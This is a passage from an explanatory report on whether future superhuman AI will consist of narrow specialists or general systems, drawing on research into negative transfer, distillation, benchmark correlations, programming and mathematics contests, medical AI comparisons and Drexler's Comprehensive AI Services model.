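Training a system in one domain can make it worse in another, an effect called negative transfer. Suppose one adjustable number inside a network gives the best legal answers at +1 and the best chemistry answers at −1. Training on both subjects pulls the number towards 0, which makes the answers in both worse. A larger network could learn to tell the subjects apart and use +1 for law and −1 for chemistry, so the conflict is partly due to limited capacity. Goldfeder and colleagues attribute negative transfer both to competition for a network's limited capacity and to training signals that pull in opposite directions, but they accept that domains with a shared structure can help each other.

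Recent experiments have found that training on more domains can both help and hurt, often in the same model. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compares a language model trained by trial and error on mathematics alone with one trained on several domains. Each attempted the 30 problems of a 2025 American mathematics competition 64 times. The broader model did better on 16 problems and worse on 11, and they tied on three. The margin is narrow and the test is small, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that broader training always makes a model worse at a given subject.

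*Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) gives more support for specialists. Its researchers made five from one base model, one each for science and mathematics, answering questions about images, reading text in images, operating software, and handling tasks for robots and other embodied agents. Each specialist led in its own domain but trailed elsewhere. However, the two strongest overall, for reading text and operating software, had trained on many domains before specialising.

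Developers often want to recombine such specialists into one model, because that is what customers want. A common technique is multi-teacher distillation, in which a student model answers questions from all the domains, the specialist for each domain grades the answer word by word, and the student adjusts. Training from one teacher can interfere with training from another. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) describes a student with two teachers that first matched the stronger teacher at mathematics, then declined towards the weaker teacher's level. Each question went to the teacher for its domain, but that teacher's influence still spread to other domains.

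Some of this interference comes from badly scaled training feedback and can be corrected. *Beyond Teacher Assignment* (2026) reports that a student with several teachers did no better than one taught by the best single specialist, and gained little of the mathematics specialist's advantage. This happened because feedback on following instructions varied several times more than feedback on mathematics, and so dominated the student's training. When the researchers rescaled the feedback, the student improved, mostly because the instruction-following teacher had less influence.

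A student model can also overtake its teachers. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), four specialists, each with about 4 billion parameters, taught a student twice that size to solve four kinds of reasoning puzzle. The student fell below the specialist on one kind when trained with the standard method, but with a revised method it quickly learned the specialists' skills and then kept improving. These were small models on narrow tasks, and superhuman skills in medicine or law might conflict in ways that puzzles don't. Still, the results suggest that interference between skills depends heavily on a model's size and training, both of which developers can change.

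### Specialising inside one system

Even if negative transfer proves hard to eliminate, and the best protein designer and the best lawyer must use different machinery, they could still be parts of the same system. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each piece of text. Because the model uses only a small part of what it stores at any moment, adding experts increases the computation per answer much less than enlarging the whole network would. Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, the base model in *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes*, is one such model. It has about 30 billion parameters and uses roughly 3 billion at a time.

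Goldfeder and colleagues present such models as evidence for their view, because they get their breadth from many specialised parts. They doubt that a system asked to fold laundry as well as proteins could match a protein specialist, unless it specialises internally through routing or dedicated sub-models. That exception removes most of the argument's support for coexistence, because a system with a protein part and a laundry part, under one owner and one set of controls, covers both domains. A system with enough such parts, each far better than human experts, is a general superintelligence, however little the parts share.

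Developers can build one of these systems out of specialists that began separately. *Open-MOPD* (2026) describes an earlier method, BTX, which trains experts on different domains and then turns some of their layers into a routed mixture. The need to specialise therefore doesn't by itself imply several systems. A later section discusses the harder question of whether a looser network of models from different owners would also count as one system.

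Goldfeder and colleagues also argue from the difficulty of planning. In the worst case, planning problems quickly become intractable, but an agent that handles only a limited range of situations can exploit their structure to avoid the worst cases. However, a general system can use the same shortcuts whenever it recognises the situation. Recognising it takes some computation, but usually much less than solving the worst case.

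### Niches and trades

A beak that cracks large seeds is clumsy with small ones, so a bird that eats both will lose to specialists wherever either kind is plentiful. Goldfeder and colleagues cite ecologists who hold that a generalist species has traits suited to several environments but never the ideal set for any of them. They add that markets work in a similar way, because firms that perform poorly go out of business. They expect customers to abandon AI models that are too expensive or too inaccurate for the work that matters.

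A bird with a beak suited to one kind of seed is worse at eating others because it cannot change its beak between meals. A computer can load different software in a fraction of a second, so it faces a similar trade-off only where skills must share the same parameters. This is negative transfer, in which learning one skill makes a system worse at another. Market selection favours whatever customers prefer, so if a hospital would rather deal with one supplier for diagnosis, scheduling and legal advice, selection will work against the specialists.

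The economic argument fits AI more closely. People divide their labour because learning a trade takes years and practice makes them faster, and they stop dividing it further when coordination takes more time than specialising saves. A patient with three illnesses, for example, may see three consultants whose prescriptions interact badly, and somebody has to take the time to sort that out.

Easy copying changes that balance. Ten thousand tax lawyers who each study for seven years spend 70,000 years studying in total. An AI system has to learn tax law only once, and its owner can then copy it as often as the hardware allows. Genewein and colleagues point out that the copies would include everything the system had learned, and that similar systems could keep pooling what they learn from experience. The time and effort of learning are the main reason no human is both a tax lawyer and a surgeon,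 but they become trivial when spread across millions of copies.

Coordination would also become easier, though it is less obvious whether this favours specialists or a general system. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* that AI agents face fewer of the drawbacks of working in groups than people do. That would help specialists cooperate, but it would help the copies of a general system at least as much, since they share an owner and have no trade secrets to keep from each other.

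Diversity, the main concern of Singer and Garzino Demo, is another reason a specialist might stay ahead. They argue that groups whose members think differently explore more possibilities and are less likely to settle too soon on a wrong answer. For decades most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on excess acid, and research into a bacterial cause nearly stopped, but the few dissenters who continued it were right. A million copies of one general system might all make a similar mistake, which a rival with a different history might avoid.

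But the doctors on both sides of that dispute were specialists in the same domain. This kind of diversity means having several approaches to one problem. Several general systems could provide it, or one developer could deliberately train varied copies of a system. Diversity is therefore a better reason to want several systems than to expect each to have its own subject.

Skills that developers can copy from one another's systems don't protect a specialist. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes merging a mathematics specialist and a programming specialist without further training. The method records how each model's layers respond to its own answers, then solves one set of linear equations per layer to find the merged model. The merged model kept most of what each specialist had gained and was more accurate on average than either. Each specialist still had a small lead in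 its own domain, but a lead that small is a weak basis for staying ahead.

However, both specialists came from the same base model, as did the five in *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes*, which explains that a shared design and vocabulary make this sort of merging possible. A company that builds its specialist from scratch and keeps the parameters secret is much less exposed to copying. Rivals could still learn from the specialist's answers if the company sold them, though more slowly. Because copying can cost outsiders far more than it costs the owner, the remaining economic argument rests mostly on secrecy and ownership.

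### Private data and cheaper answers

Data can be even harder to copy than skills. A drug company may have unpublished records of forty years of failed experiments, and a rival can't work out exactly what happened in those experiments, however much computing power it has. If the records are essential for designing certain drugs, a system trained on them could keep its lead indefinitely.

A specialist's advantage in data may not last. AlphaGo started from a vast record of games between people. Less than two years later, MIRI notes, AlphaGo Zero reached a far higher level by teaching itself through three days of self-play, and the record was no longer an advantage. The same could happen in any domain where a system can generate its own experience, and programming and mathematics are obvious candidates. It is less likely in medicine. Genewein and colleagues list experiments on living organisms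 among those that may be impossible to simulate accurately, in which case even a superintelligence would have to wait for the results.

Private data also keeps systems narrow only if their owners can't get a general system to start from, or don't want to pay for one. Otherwise, the drug company could license a general system and train its own copy on the secret records. That copy would have the company's lead in drug design and could also do everything else the general system could. If other companies did the same, the result would be several general systems with different strengths.

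The remaining advantage is price, because a small specialist usually costs less to run than a large general system, and many customers will accept slightly worse work for much less money. Suppose a specialist reads a medical scan for 1p and is wrong 1 per cent of the time, while a general system charges 20p and is wrong 0.8 per cent of the time. Over ten million scans, the general system costs £1.9 million more and makes 20,000 fewer mistakes, so each mistake avoided costs £95. A hospital would probably pay that to avoid missing a tumour, but a firm sorting holiday photographs would not pay it to avoid a sorting error.

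Falling prices weaken this advantage. Genewein and colleagues estimate that, if recent trends continue, the computing cost of a fixed task will fall at least fourfold a year. If both prices fell at that rate for three years, the general system would still be 20 times as expensive, but avoiding each mistake would cost only about £1.50. Customers would then care more about quality. New, more demanding tasks might keep some bills high, especially in fields such as cyber-defence, where each side must try to outspend the other.

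A low price can also keep a specialist in business when a general system does its job better. This example is therefore a case of *one general system* rather than *specialists only*, because the general system reads scans better and the specialist survives only by being cheaper.

### What splitting a budget costs

The remaining arguments mostly depend on how much a system loses by dividing its resources, which a simple calculation can help us judge. Researchers have often found that an AI model's error follows a power law, falling as the amount of computation used to train it, or compute, increases. Suppose error is proportional to compute to the power −0.1, so that ten times the compute cuts error by about 21 per cent. The exponent and the other figures here are invented for illustration.

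If a specialist uses one unit of compute on one domain and a general system divides the same amount equally among ten, each of the ten gets a tenth of a unit. The general system's error in each domain is then 0.1 to the power −0.1, or about 1.26, times the specialist's.

Now suppose that half of the training in other domains transfers. In any one domain, the general system has its own 0.1 units plus half of the 0.9 units it used elsewhere, for a total of 0.55. Its error is only about 6 per cent higher than the specialist's. If it also has ten times the budget, it has the equivalent of 5.5 units in every domain, and its error is about 16 per cent lower than the specialist's.

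| General system's budget (specialist = 1) | Share of other training that transfers | Effective compute in each domain | Error compared with the specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5% | 0.055 | 34% higher |
| 1 | None | 0.1 | 26% higher |
| 1 | Half | 0.55 | 6% higher |
| 10 | −5% | 0.55 | 6% higher |
| 10 | None | 1 | Equal |
| 10 | Half | 5.5 | 16% lower |

The rows with −5 per cent represent mild negative transfer, where each unit spent in another domain cancels a twentieth of a unit in the specialist's domain. The general system would then need about 18 times the specialist's budget to draw level, compared with ten times if nothing transfers and 1.8 times if half of its training transfers.

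The exponent changes the size of the gaps but not which system is ahead. At −0.3 instead of −0.1, the general system would have twice the specialist's error with an equal budget and no transfer, and 40 per cent less error than the specialist with ten times the budget and half its training transferring. In every version, the general system leads when its effective compute in a domain is above 1 and trails when it is below.

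The model leaves out private data. Without access to such data, the general system might be unable to reduce its error below some level, however large its budget. The model also treats all domains as equally related, whereas training in chemistry surely helps with protein design more than training in diplomacy does. A real general system might therefore lead in a cluster of related domains and trail in an isolated one.

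Within those limits, the outcome depends on how much training transfers and how far budgets are pooled. A general system can raise money from customers in all ten domains, so its budget could quite plausibly be several times larger than any one specialist's. A specialist could match that budget if its own market were rich enough, but it would have to earn as much from one domain as the general system earns from ten. If it did, and half the general system's training transferred, the specialist would regain its 6 per cent advantage.

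## How do specialised and general AI systems compare today?

If a system can cover many subjects without losing much depth, then models that are good at one subject should usually be good at others, any lead that specialists have should be small or brief, and training in one subject should help with the rest. Researchers have tested all three predictions, mostly on language models. General systems do well when the work consists of text and a computer can mark the answers. In other fields there is less evidence, and some specialists are far ahead.

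### One factor behind many scores

Suppose researchers give the same eight tests to many language models and plot each model's scores as a point in eight dimensions, one for each test. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which these points differ most, called the first principal component, then the direction at right angles to it in which they differ most, and so on. If models that do well on one test do well on all of them, the points lie close to a line, and the first component accounts for most of the variation. If skills such as law and programming were unrelated, several components would account for similar shares of the variation.

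In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) applied principal component analysis to the test scores of 77 models from 21 families. The tests covered general knowledge, common sense, school mathematics, programming, truthfulness and languages other than English. The first component, roughly a weighted average of all the tests, accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the variation, and the first three together accounted for about 97 per cent. The second component emphasised mathematics and programming, and the third was mostly programming. The sample included StarCoder and CodeLlama, two models trained specifically on code, so it isn't surprising that programming scores varied partly independently of the others.

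Psychologists have long known that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, looked for the same pattern in the results of 591 language models on 12 tests. Every pair of tests was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. A single general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variation, compared with 40 to 50 per cent in people. Ilić and Gignac had also expected separate factors for reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge, but found only one, which combined reading with knowledge.

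The general factor is larger when the average correlation between tests is higher. If every pair among k tests has the same correlation r, the first principal component accounts for (1 + (k − 1)r)/k of the variation. With 12 tests, a correlation of 0.73 gives 75 per cent, and a correlation of 0.475, about the human figure, gives 52 per cent. Ilić and Gignac's 66 per cent is lower than 75 partly because their method, factor analysis, separates out variation specific to one test or group of tests.

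The choice of tests probably made this factor look stronger than it is. Nine of the 12 tests came from one collection of multiple-choice questions, and none measured spatial ability, which is why Ilić and Gignac declined to call the factor general intelligence. Long tests also give more reliable scores, which raises correlations. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that another 2023 study, by Burnell and colleagues, found three factors where Ilić found one, and attributes such conflicts partly to sets of tests that leave out relevant abilities.

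Harder tests and newer models give a weaker version of the same result. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an analysis by the research organisation Epoch AI, used benchmarks created since 2023, including graduate-level science questions, research mathematics, software repair and computer games. The first component accounted for about half of the variation, and every benchmark contributed positively to it. Only one other component explained more variation than would be expected from random data, and only slightly more. Models that scored high on it were good at operating computers and doing office tasks, but relatively poor at advanced mathematics and understanding video. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, hence the name "Claudiness".

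Epoch AI publishes a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains the method, which places the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark on one scale, so that models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for two in different categories. How models rank on one benchmark therefore predicts their ranking in a different category almost as well as in the same category.

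It is unclear from these figures why the scores rise together. Epoch AI describes two possible explanations. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on every task, so a developer who improves that ability improves the model at all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all.

A contingent world could produce a strong general factor. Suppose that ten skills have nothing in common, but developers improve all of them every year. Across a long series of models, this progress gives the scores in each skill a standard deviation of 20 points, and each model's strengths and weaknesses add independent variation with a standard deviation of 5. The correlation between any two skills is then 400/425, or 0.94, and the first component accounts for about 95 per cent of the variation. Among models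 released within a few months of each other, progress might add a standard deviation of only 5 points. The correlation would then fall to 0.5 and the first component's share to 55 per cent, although the skills are as unrelated as before.

Epoch AI warned that the age range of the models affects its correlations between benchmark scores. Some benchmarks cover models from 2019 to 2025, and models released that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Epoch AI also had to estimate missing scores for its principal component analysis from those of similar models, which probably makes the data look more uniform than they are.

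Epoch AI took Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on programming agents had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. In a contingent world, a developer with enough data and computing power could still build a general system by training a model in one domain after another, and Epoch AI doubted that there was any limit in principle. But the developer would have to pay for each improvement separately. Specialised systems would therefore have better prospects if investment slowed, since developers could no longer afford to improve general models in every domain.

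A general factor is also limited as evidence about coexistence because it describes how models differ from each other, not how they compare with people. If every model scored 5 per cent on a test of diplomacy, the test would add nothing to the variation between models, and the factor would look just as strong even though every model was very bad at diplomacy.

The samples also exclude specialised systems, which are the most likely to break the pattern. A chess engine can't answer questions about European history, and Epoch AI included only models with scores on at least eight benchmarks. A strong general factor among language models therefore doesn't rule out that a specialised system outperforms them in its own domain. Testing that requires comparing the two directly in that domain.

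### Programming contests

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) gives the clearest comparison. It compares two of OpenAI's general models, o1 and its successor o3, with o1-ioi, a version of o1 that the company adapted for the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a yearly programming contest for school pupils.

OpenAI made o1-ioi by training o1 further on hard programming problems and adding a human-designed procedure for choosing which answers to submit. For each part of a problem, the system wrote 10,000 programs and ran them on test inputs it had also written. It grouped the programs that gave identical outputs, ranked the groups, and submitted up to 50 programs per problem, the limit for human contestants.

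OpenAI also tested the models on past contests from CodeForces, a website where programmers compete and receive ratings.

| System | CodeForces rating | Percentile among human competitors |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1 with extra training on programming | 1807 | 93rd |
| The same, discarding programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | 96th |
| o1-ioi with its full selection procedure | 2214 | 98th |
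| o3, early version | 2724 | 99.8th |

Specialising raised o1-ioi's rating 541 points above that of the general model it came from. Further training added 134 of those points, and better ways of choosing among its answers added the other 407. The next general model, o3, was rated 510 points above o1-ioi. If the ratings work like chess ratings, o3 would finish ahead of o1-ioi about 95 per cent of the time.

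The olympiad gave a similar result. In the live 2024 contest, o1-ioi scored 213 out of 600, which put it in the 49th percentile. OpenAI later gave o3 the same problems with the same limit on submissions, and it scored about 396, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. o3 wrote only about a thousand programs per problem, and OpenAI simply submitted the 50 on which o3 had used the most computation. During training, o3 had learned to do part of what the selection procedure did for o1-ioi. For example, it often wrote a slow, simple program to check the output of a fast, complicated one.

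The comparison favours o3, which had much more reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards for success). A contest version of o3 might have beaten o3 by as much as o1-ioi beat o1, so the results don't show that specialising is useless. They suggest that it helped less than one generation of general progress, and that its benefit didn't last long. The live contest took place in September 2024, and OpenAI published o3's higher scores in February 2025.

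Developers still build systems that specialise in coding contests. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC, which learned from worked solutions to contest problems but had no reinforcement learning on code. It scored 304 on the problems from IOI 2025, and 502 after five rounds of a procedure for correcting its answers. Its developers then built a separate system for IOI 2026 and entered it in the live contest. As with o1-ioi, much of the improvement came after training, from how the system handled its answers.

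### Mathematics, chess and proteins

Dedicated systems also lost their lead in olympiad mathematics within about a year. In July 2024, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, two systems built for mathematical proof, together solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. They earned 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into a formal language first, and some solutions took up to three days. In July 2025, Google DeepMind reported that an advanced version of Gemini, its general model, solved five of that year's six problems within the contest's time limit, working in ordinary English. OpenAI reported the same score, 35 points, for an experimental general model.

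The problems were different each year, so the comparison is inexact. Dedicated provers also write proofs in a formal language that a computer can check line by line, whereas readers may miss an error in an English proof. The scores don't measure this advantage, and it may not last either, because general models can learn to write formal proofs too.

In chess, dedicated programs are much further ahead. Engines such as Stockfish examine millions of positions a second. At a chess tournament for general language models held by Google's data-science website Kaggle in August 2025, even some of the strongest models lost pieces through elementary blunders. General models have improved since then, but they use vastly more computation than an engine on each position they consider, so they would be an inefficient way to match one.

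Specialised design has also made a large difference in predicting protein structure. AlphaFold 2 achieved a median accuracy score of 92.4 out of 100 in the 2020 round of CASP, a contest in which teams predict the shapes of proteins whose structures laboratories have measured but not yet published. Its network directly represents the distances between parts of a protein, and it learns from a public archive of measured structures and from related proteins in other species. A language model that reads the protein's sequence as ordinary text has none of these features.

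Stockfish's lead in chess and AlphaFold's in predicting protein structures are too narrow to be much evidence about coexistence. Predicting a protein's structure is only one task within drug discovery, which also needs chemistry, toxicology and clinical trial design. A general model with computer access can also run Stockfish or AlphaFold. If using such tools counts, the model may cover chess even if it plays badly unaided.

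Specialised systems still lead general ones where the best method relies on something other than processing language, such as searching through millions of game positions or modelling the geometry of a molecule. They have lost their lead on tasks that consist of reading a problem and writing a solution. Medicine involves both kinds of work, but most comparisons of medical systems test only the written work.

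### Medical specialists

*Bottom-up Domain-specific Superintelligence* (Dedhia, Kansal and Jha, 2025) makes the most ambitious claim for a specialised medical AI. The researchers started with a knowledge graph, a database of simple facts that each link two things. One link might be that diabetes can lead to kidney disease, and another that kidney disease can cause anaemia. They followed chains of links to generate 24,000 multiple-choice questions, each with a written line of reasoning, and used them to train QwQ-32B, an open general model. Training took about 20 hours on eight processors.

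The resulting specialist, QwQ-Med-3, beat two leading general models, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, on a new test called ICD-Bench. The test has 3,675 questions spread evenly over 15 categories of disease. QwQ-Med-3's lead was smallest on common conditions, such as cancers and diseases of the heart and lungs, and larger on less common ones, such as congenital abnormalities, which probably appeared less often in the general models' training data.

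A smaller specialist from the same group had similar success against newer general models. In *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, Kansal and Jha (2026) trained a model with 14 billion parameters on questions based on chains of facts with up to three links. They rewarded it for answering correctly and for mentioning the facts in the chain. It answered 84 per cent of ICD-Bench correctly, and 89 per cent of the questions with chains of five links, which were longer than any it had trained on. On the longer chains it beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, both released in late 2025.

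ICD-Bench favours these specialists, however. Its questions come from the same graph and the same method as their training questions. Dedhia and colleagues removed any training question whose chain exactly matched a test question's, but deliberately kept those that shared only some links. They also gave the proprietary general models one attempt at each question, while QwQ-Med-3 could combine up to 16 attempts. The 89 per cent score on five-link questions represents 201 correct answers out of only 225.

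The answer key may be unreliable in places. In one sample question from Kansal and Jha, the patient has normal levels of two complement proteins, which are part of the immune system, yet the answer marked correct lists overactive complement as part of the cause. Normal levels may not rule that out, but a careful doctor might hesitate to choose that answer. A model that has learned the graph's links is probably more likely to choose it, because the answer came from the same graph.

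Comparisons on clinical cases have variously favoured specialised systems, general systems, or neither. *GastroGPT* reports on a model customised for gastroenterology. Experts who did not know which system had written each answer gave it an average of 8.3 out of 10 on simulated cases, compared with 5.6 to 7.8 for general models, and it did better on six of seven tasks. Zheng and colleagues (2026) found no significant difference between Qiyuan 3.0.1, a specialist in critical care, and two general models, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek V3.1. *AI-enabled clinical decision support in breast cancer care*, another blinded comparison, reports higher ratings for the general model ChatGPT-5 Thinking than for two medical systems, OpenEvidence and Prof. Valmed.

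These results are hard to combine into one estimate of the specialists' advantage, because each study used different cases and general models, and GastroGPT was a small proof of concept. None of the studies shows superhuman performance. In Zheng and colleagues' study, for instance, every model's first-choice diagnosis was right less than 70 per cent of the time. The specialists' clearest wins came on a test built from their own training material and on simulated cases, which should make a large advantage in ordinary practice seem less likely.

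Even a real lead in medical reasoning might not last. QwQ-Med-3 began as a general model and became a specialist after less than a day of training. Any company with a general model and access to the same graph could repeat that training, and could mix the medical questions with its other training data to preserve the model's general abilities.

Regulation may protect specialised medical systems for longer. Prof. Valmed is certified as a medical device in the European Union, and OpenEvidence complies with American rules on patient data. Doctors can therefore use them with real patients' records, which they have generally been unable to do with public chatbots. Official approval, like a low price, could keep a specialised system in use after a general one had overtaken it.

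### Does training in mathematics help elsewhere?

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, only on mathematics and then tested them on other subjects. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer. Another learned to imitate worked solutions from a larger model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on some of the tests.

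| Test | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| Science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Medicine (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| Spotting false claims (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 |

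Reinforcement learning on mathematics improved every score in the table. Imitation helped almost as much with mathematics and science, but it made the model worse at programming and medicine and much worse at the last two tests. Huan and colleagues also surveyed more than 20 existing models and found that those that had learned by reinforcement kept or improved their other abilities more often than those that had learned by imitation.

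The size of the transfer is less certain. Huan and colleagues measured it by dividing the average relative gain on other tests by the average relative gain in mathematics. A test with a very low starting score can dominate this measure. The planning score rose from 10.7 to 65.4 per cent, a relative gain of 511 per cent, which made up about 87 per cent of the total relative gain on the four tests of reasoning outside mathematics. The untrained model may have scored so low partly because it didn't answer in the required form, so some of the improvement may have had little to do with planning. The gains of 15 points in science and 11 in programming are more persuasive evidence of transfer. Medicine gained less than 3 points, perhaps because training in mathematics teaches a model careful reasoning but not medical facts, such as which drugs interact.

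Huan and colleagues suggested that reinforcement learning transfers better than imitation because it disturbs a model's internal representations less. By their own measure, however, the two methods disturbed the representations about equally on everyday language tasks, by 36.9 units for reinforcement and 38.2 for imitation. The two copies' scores differed most on those tasks, so the explanation must be incomplete.

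In a newer experiment, reported in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that transfer also depends on the model. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tests one improved while the other got worse. When the researchers added 5,000 programming problems to Qwen3's training, it improved at programming but not at everything else. The advantage of reinforcement over imitation was also inconsistent. On the hardest set of GPQA science questions, the copy of Qwen3 trained by imitation did better than those trained by reinforcement, the reverse of Huan and colleagues' result.

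Cheng and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which an AI system first picks a strategy and then carries it out. Training on mathematics strengthens some strategies and suppresses others. Let K be the set of strategies that training keeps, and V the set that would work on some new problem. In the idealised limit of long training,

probability of choosing a working strategy = p(K ∩ V) / p(K),

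where p is how often the original model would have chosen a strategy in the given set, and K ∩ V contains the strategies that belong to both.

Suppose the original model uses strategy A 60 per cent of the time on a new kind of problem, B 30 per cent and C 10 per cent. Suppose also that training in mathematics keeps only A and B. If A and B work but C doesn't, the chance of choosing a working strategy rises from 90 to 100 per cent. If only B works, it rises from 30 to 33 per cent. If only C works, it falls from 10 per cent to zero. The same training can help in one domain and do serious harm in another. It can also affect two models differently, because they start out using the strategies in different proportions.

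The researchers found some evidence for this in Qwen3's answers. They asked the model 240 questions before and after training, collecting 16 answers to each question both times. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13 per cent of the trained model's answers used a strategy that hadn't appeared in the original model's 16 answers to the same question. Those strategies might be new, or the original model might have used them too rarely for them to show up in 16 answers.

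A narrower range of strategies can hurt a specialist even in its own subject. In mathematics, the trained models often solved more problems than the originals at the first attempt but fewer within 1,024 attempts. But on BoxNet, a reasoning task where the original Qwen3 rarely succeeded, training in mathematics raised its success rate from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent on the first attempt and from 34 to 51 per cent within 1,024. If a project needs only one success in a thousand attempts, as a search for a new drug or proof might, a specialist that has settled on a few reliable strategies may be a worse choice than the model it came from.

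These models were fairly small, at 12 to 14 billion parameters, and larger ones may transfer more between domains. But the results show that how much training in one domain helps in another depends on the domains. A developer that wants breadth can't count on mathematics training to supply it, and has to test each domain and add data where the model falls short. This is closer to Epoch AI's contingent world than to its deep one, although the gains in science and programming show that the domains are somewhat related.

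### When general models lead on different tests

The largest general models also lead on different benchmarks. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. In OpenAI's own table, however, it trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on Humanity's Last Exam, which has expert-level questions from many subjects. With tools, Astra scored 57.2 per cent and Fable 65.0 per cent.

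A gap of nearly 8 points is unlikely to be due to chance. The exam has about 2,500 questions, so luck would rarely separate two equally good models by more than 3 points. Differences in the tools available to each model, or in how long each could work on a question, might explain some of the gap. The rest is probably a real difference in ability, though not necessarily one that comes from specialisation.

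Suppose one model scores 80 in law and 70 in chemistry, and another scores 70 in law and 80 in chemistry. A customer could manage with either. If the first model scored 80 and 10, and the second 10 and 80, the customer would need both. The gap between Astra and Fable is much more like the first case. Claudiness, which reflects a consistent difference between two companies' models, is also like the first case because it is small compared with what all the models have in common.

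Such differences could grow. If Anthropic kept putting most of its effort into agents that operate computers, and OpenAI put most of its effort into mathematics, their models might eventually specialise in different fields. But both companies sell to mostly the same customers, who want a single product for programming, research and office work. Unless that changes, each company has good reason to fix its model's weaknesses. If these models became superhuman with their current strengths and weaknesses, the likely result would be *several general systems* rather than *specialists only*.

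That conclusion covers only the abilities that benchmarks measure. Epoch AI sorted the benchmarks in its correlation study into mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", and most of them use tasks that a model can finish at a computer and a program can mark. Few benchmarks for language models test surgery, treaty negotiation, factory management or running a clinical trial, because such work is slow, physical or hard to score. As a result, there are usually no scores showing how well a general model performs in those fields.

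Researchers most often compare general models with specialists on tasks that a program can mark. These tasks are also the easiest to use for reinforcement learning, because the program can supply the reward, so general models have had the most practice on them. The published comparisons therefore probably understate how far a specialised system could outperform a general one in a field where feedback is slow or expensive.

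## Would a network of specialists amount to one general superintelligence?

Specialists that keep their lead in separate fields can still work together. If enough of them were connected, a customer could send the network any request and get back superhuman work, much as from a single general system. The network would meet the coverage criterion even though none of its members did. Whether this makes it one general superintelligence depends mainly on who controls the members. If one owner directs them all, the network is a general system in practice, but a market in which rival owners' specialists trade with each other is not, even if it can produce the same things.

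### Comprehensive AI services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler argued that AI could become generally capable without anyone building a general agent, meaning a single system that pursues its own goals across every field. He called his model Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). Its basic unit is the service, a task that a system performs for a person or another program.

Most of these services perform bounded tasks, which have a limited scope and must finish within a limited time and cost. A translation program, for example, takes a sentence in one language and returns it in another. However well it translates, it has no aim beyond that sentence, so it has no use for extra money or power. Drexler also expected that developers optimising a system for one task would remove abilities the task doesn't need, because those abilities use computing power. He compared this with vehicles,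 where a racing car can't carry a load of passengers and a bus will never set a land speed record.

A bounded task may still require wide knowledge. Good translation, for example, takes some understanding of sport, technical subjects and human motives. Drexler therefore expected specialists to train on diverse, overlapping domains. A module that translates chemistry textbooks would benefit from training on mathematics texts, and one that translates histories of chemistry would benefit from training on both chemistry and general history.

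Services also use one another. A service that designs aircraft might use others for airflow, materials and safety rules, and each of those might use narrower ones. A system could choose among thousands of services by representing each task and service as a list of numbers, then sending each task to the service with the most similar list. Suppose a task is (0.8, 0.6) and two services are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives a similarity of 0.80 for the first service and 0.96 for the second, so the task goes to the second. Real systems use tens to thousands of numbers per list. Drexler pictured the services as tiles covering a space of possible tasks, with gaps where nobody has built a suitable service yet.

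A collection of specialised services is general if some of them can build new services for tasks the existing ones can't do. Suppose a farmer needs a program that recognises a new crop disease. One service would work out what the farmer needs, another would design and train a model, and others would test it and look for faults. The new program would be a separate product, so the services that built it wouldn't have to change. Other services can improve the builders in the same way. The collection can keep adding abilities even though each service performs only its own task. Drexler concluded that this general capacity is "not itself a thing or an agent".

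CAIS supports the *specialists only* case less than it first appears to. Drexler denied that general ability requires a general agent, but he wrote that the "comprehensive" in CAIS is effectively equivalent to the "general" in AGI. A company that owned the whole pool of services would have a system that covered every domain, and could offer it to customers through a single interface. That system might well be safer than an agent with its own aims, but the premise that no system covers all domains would be false.

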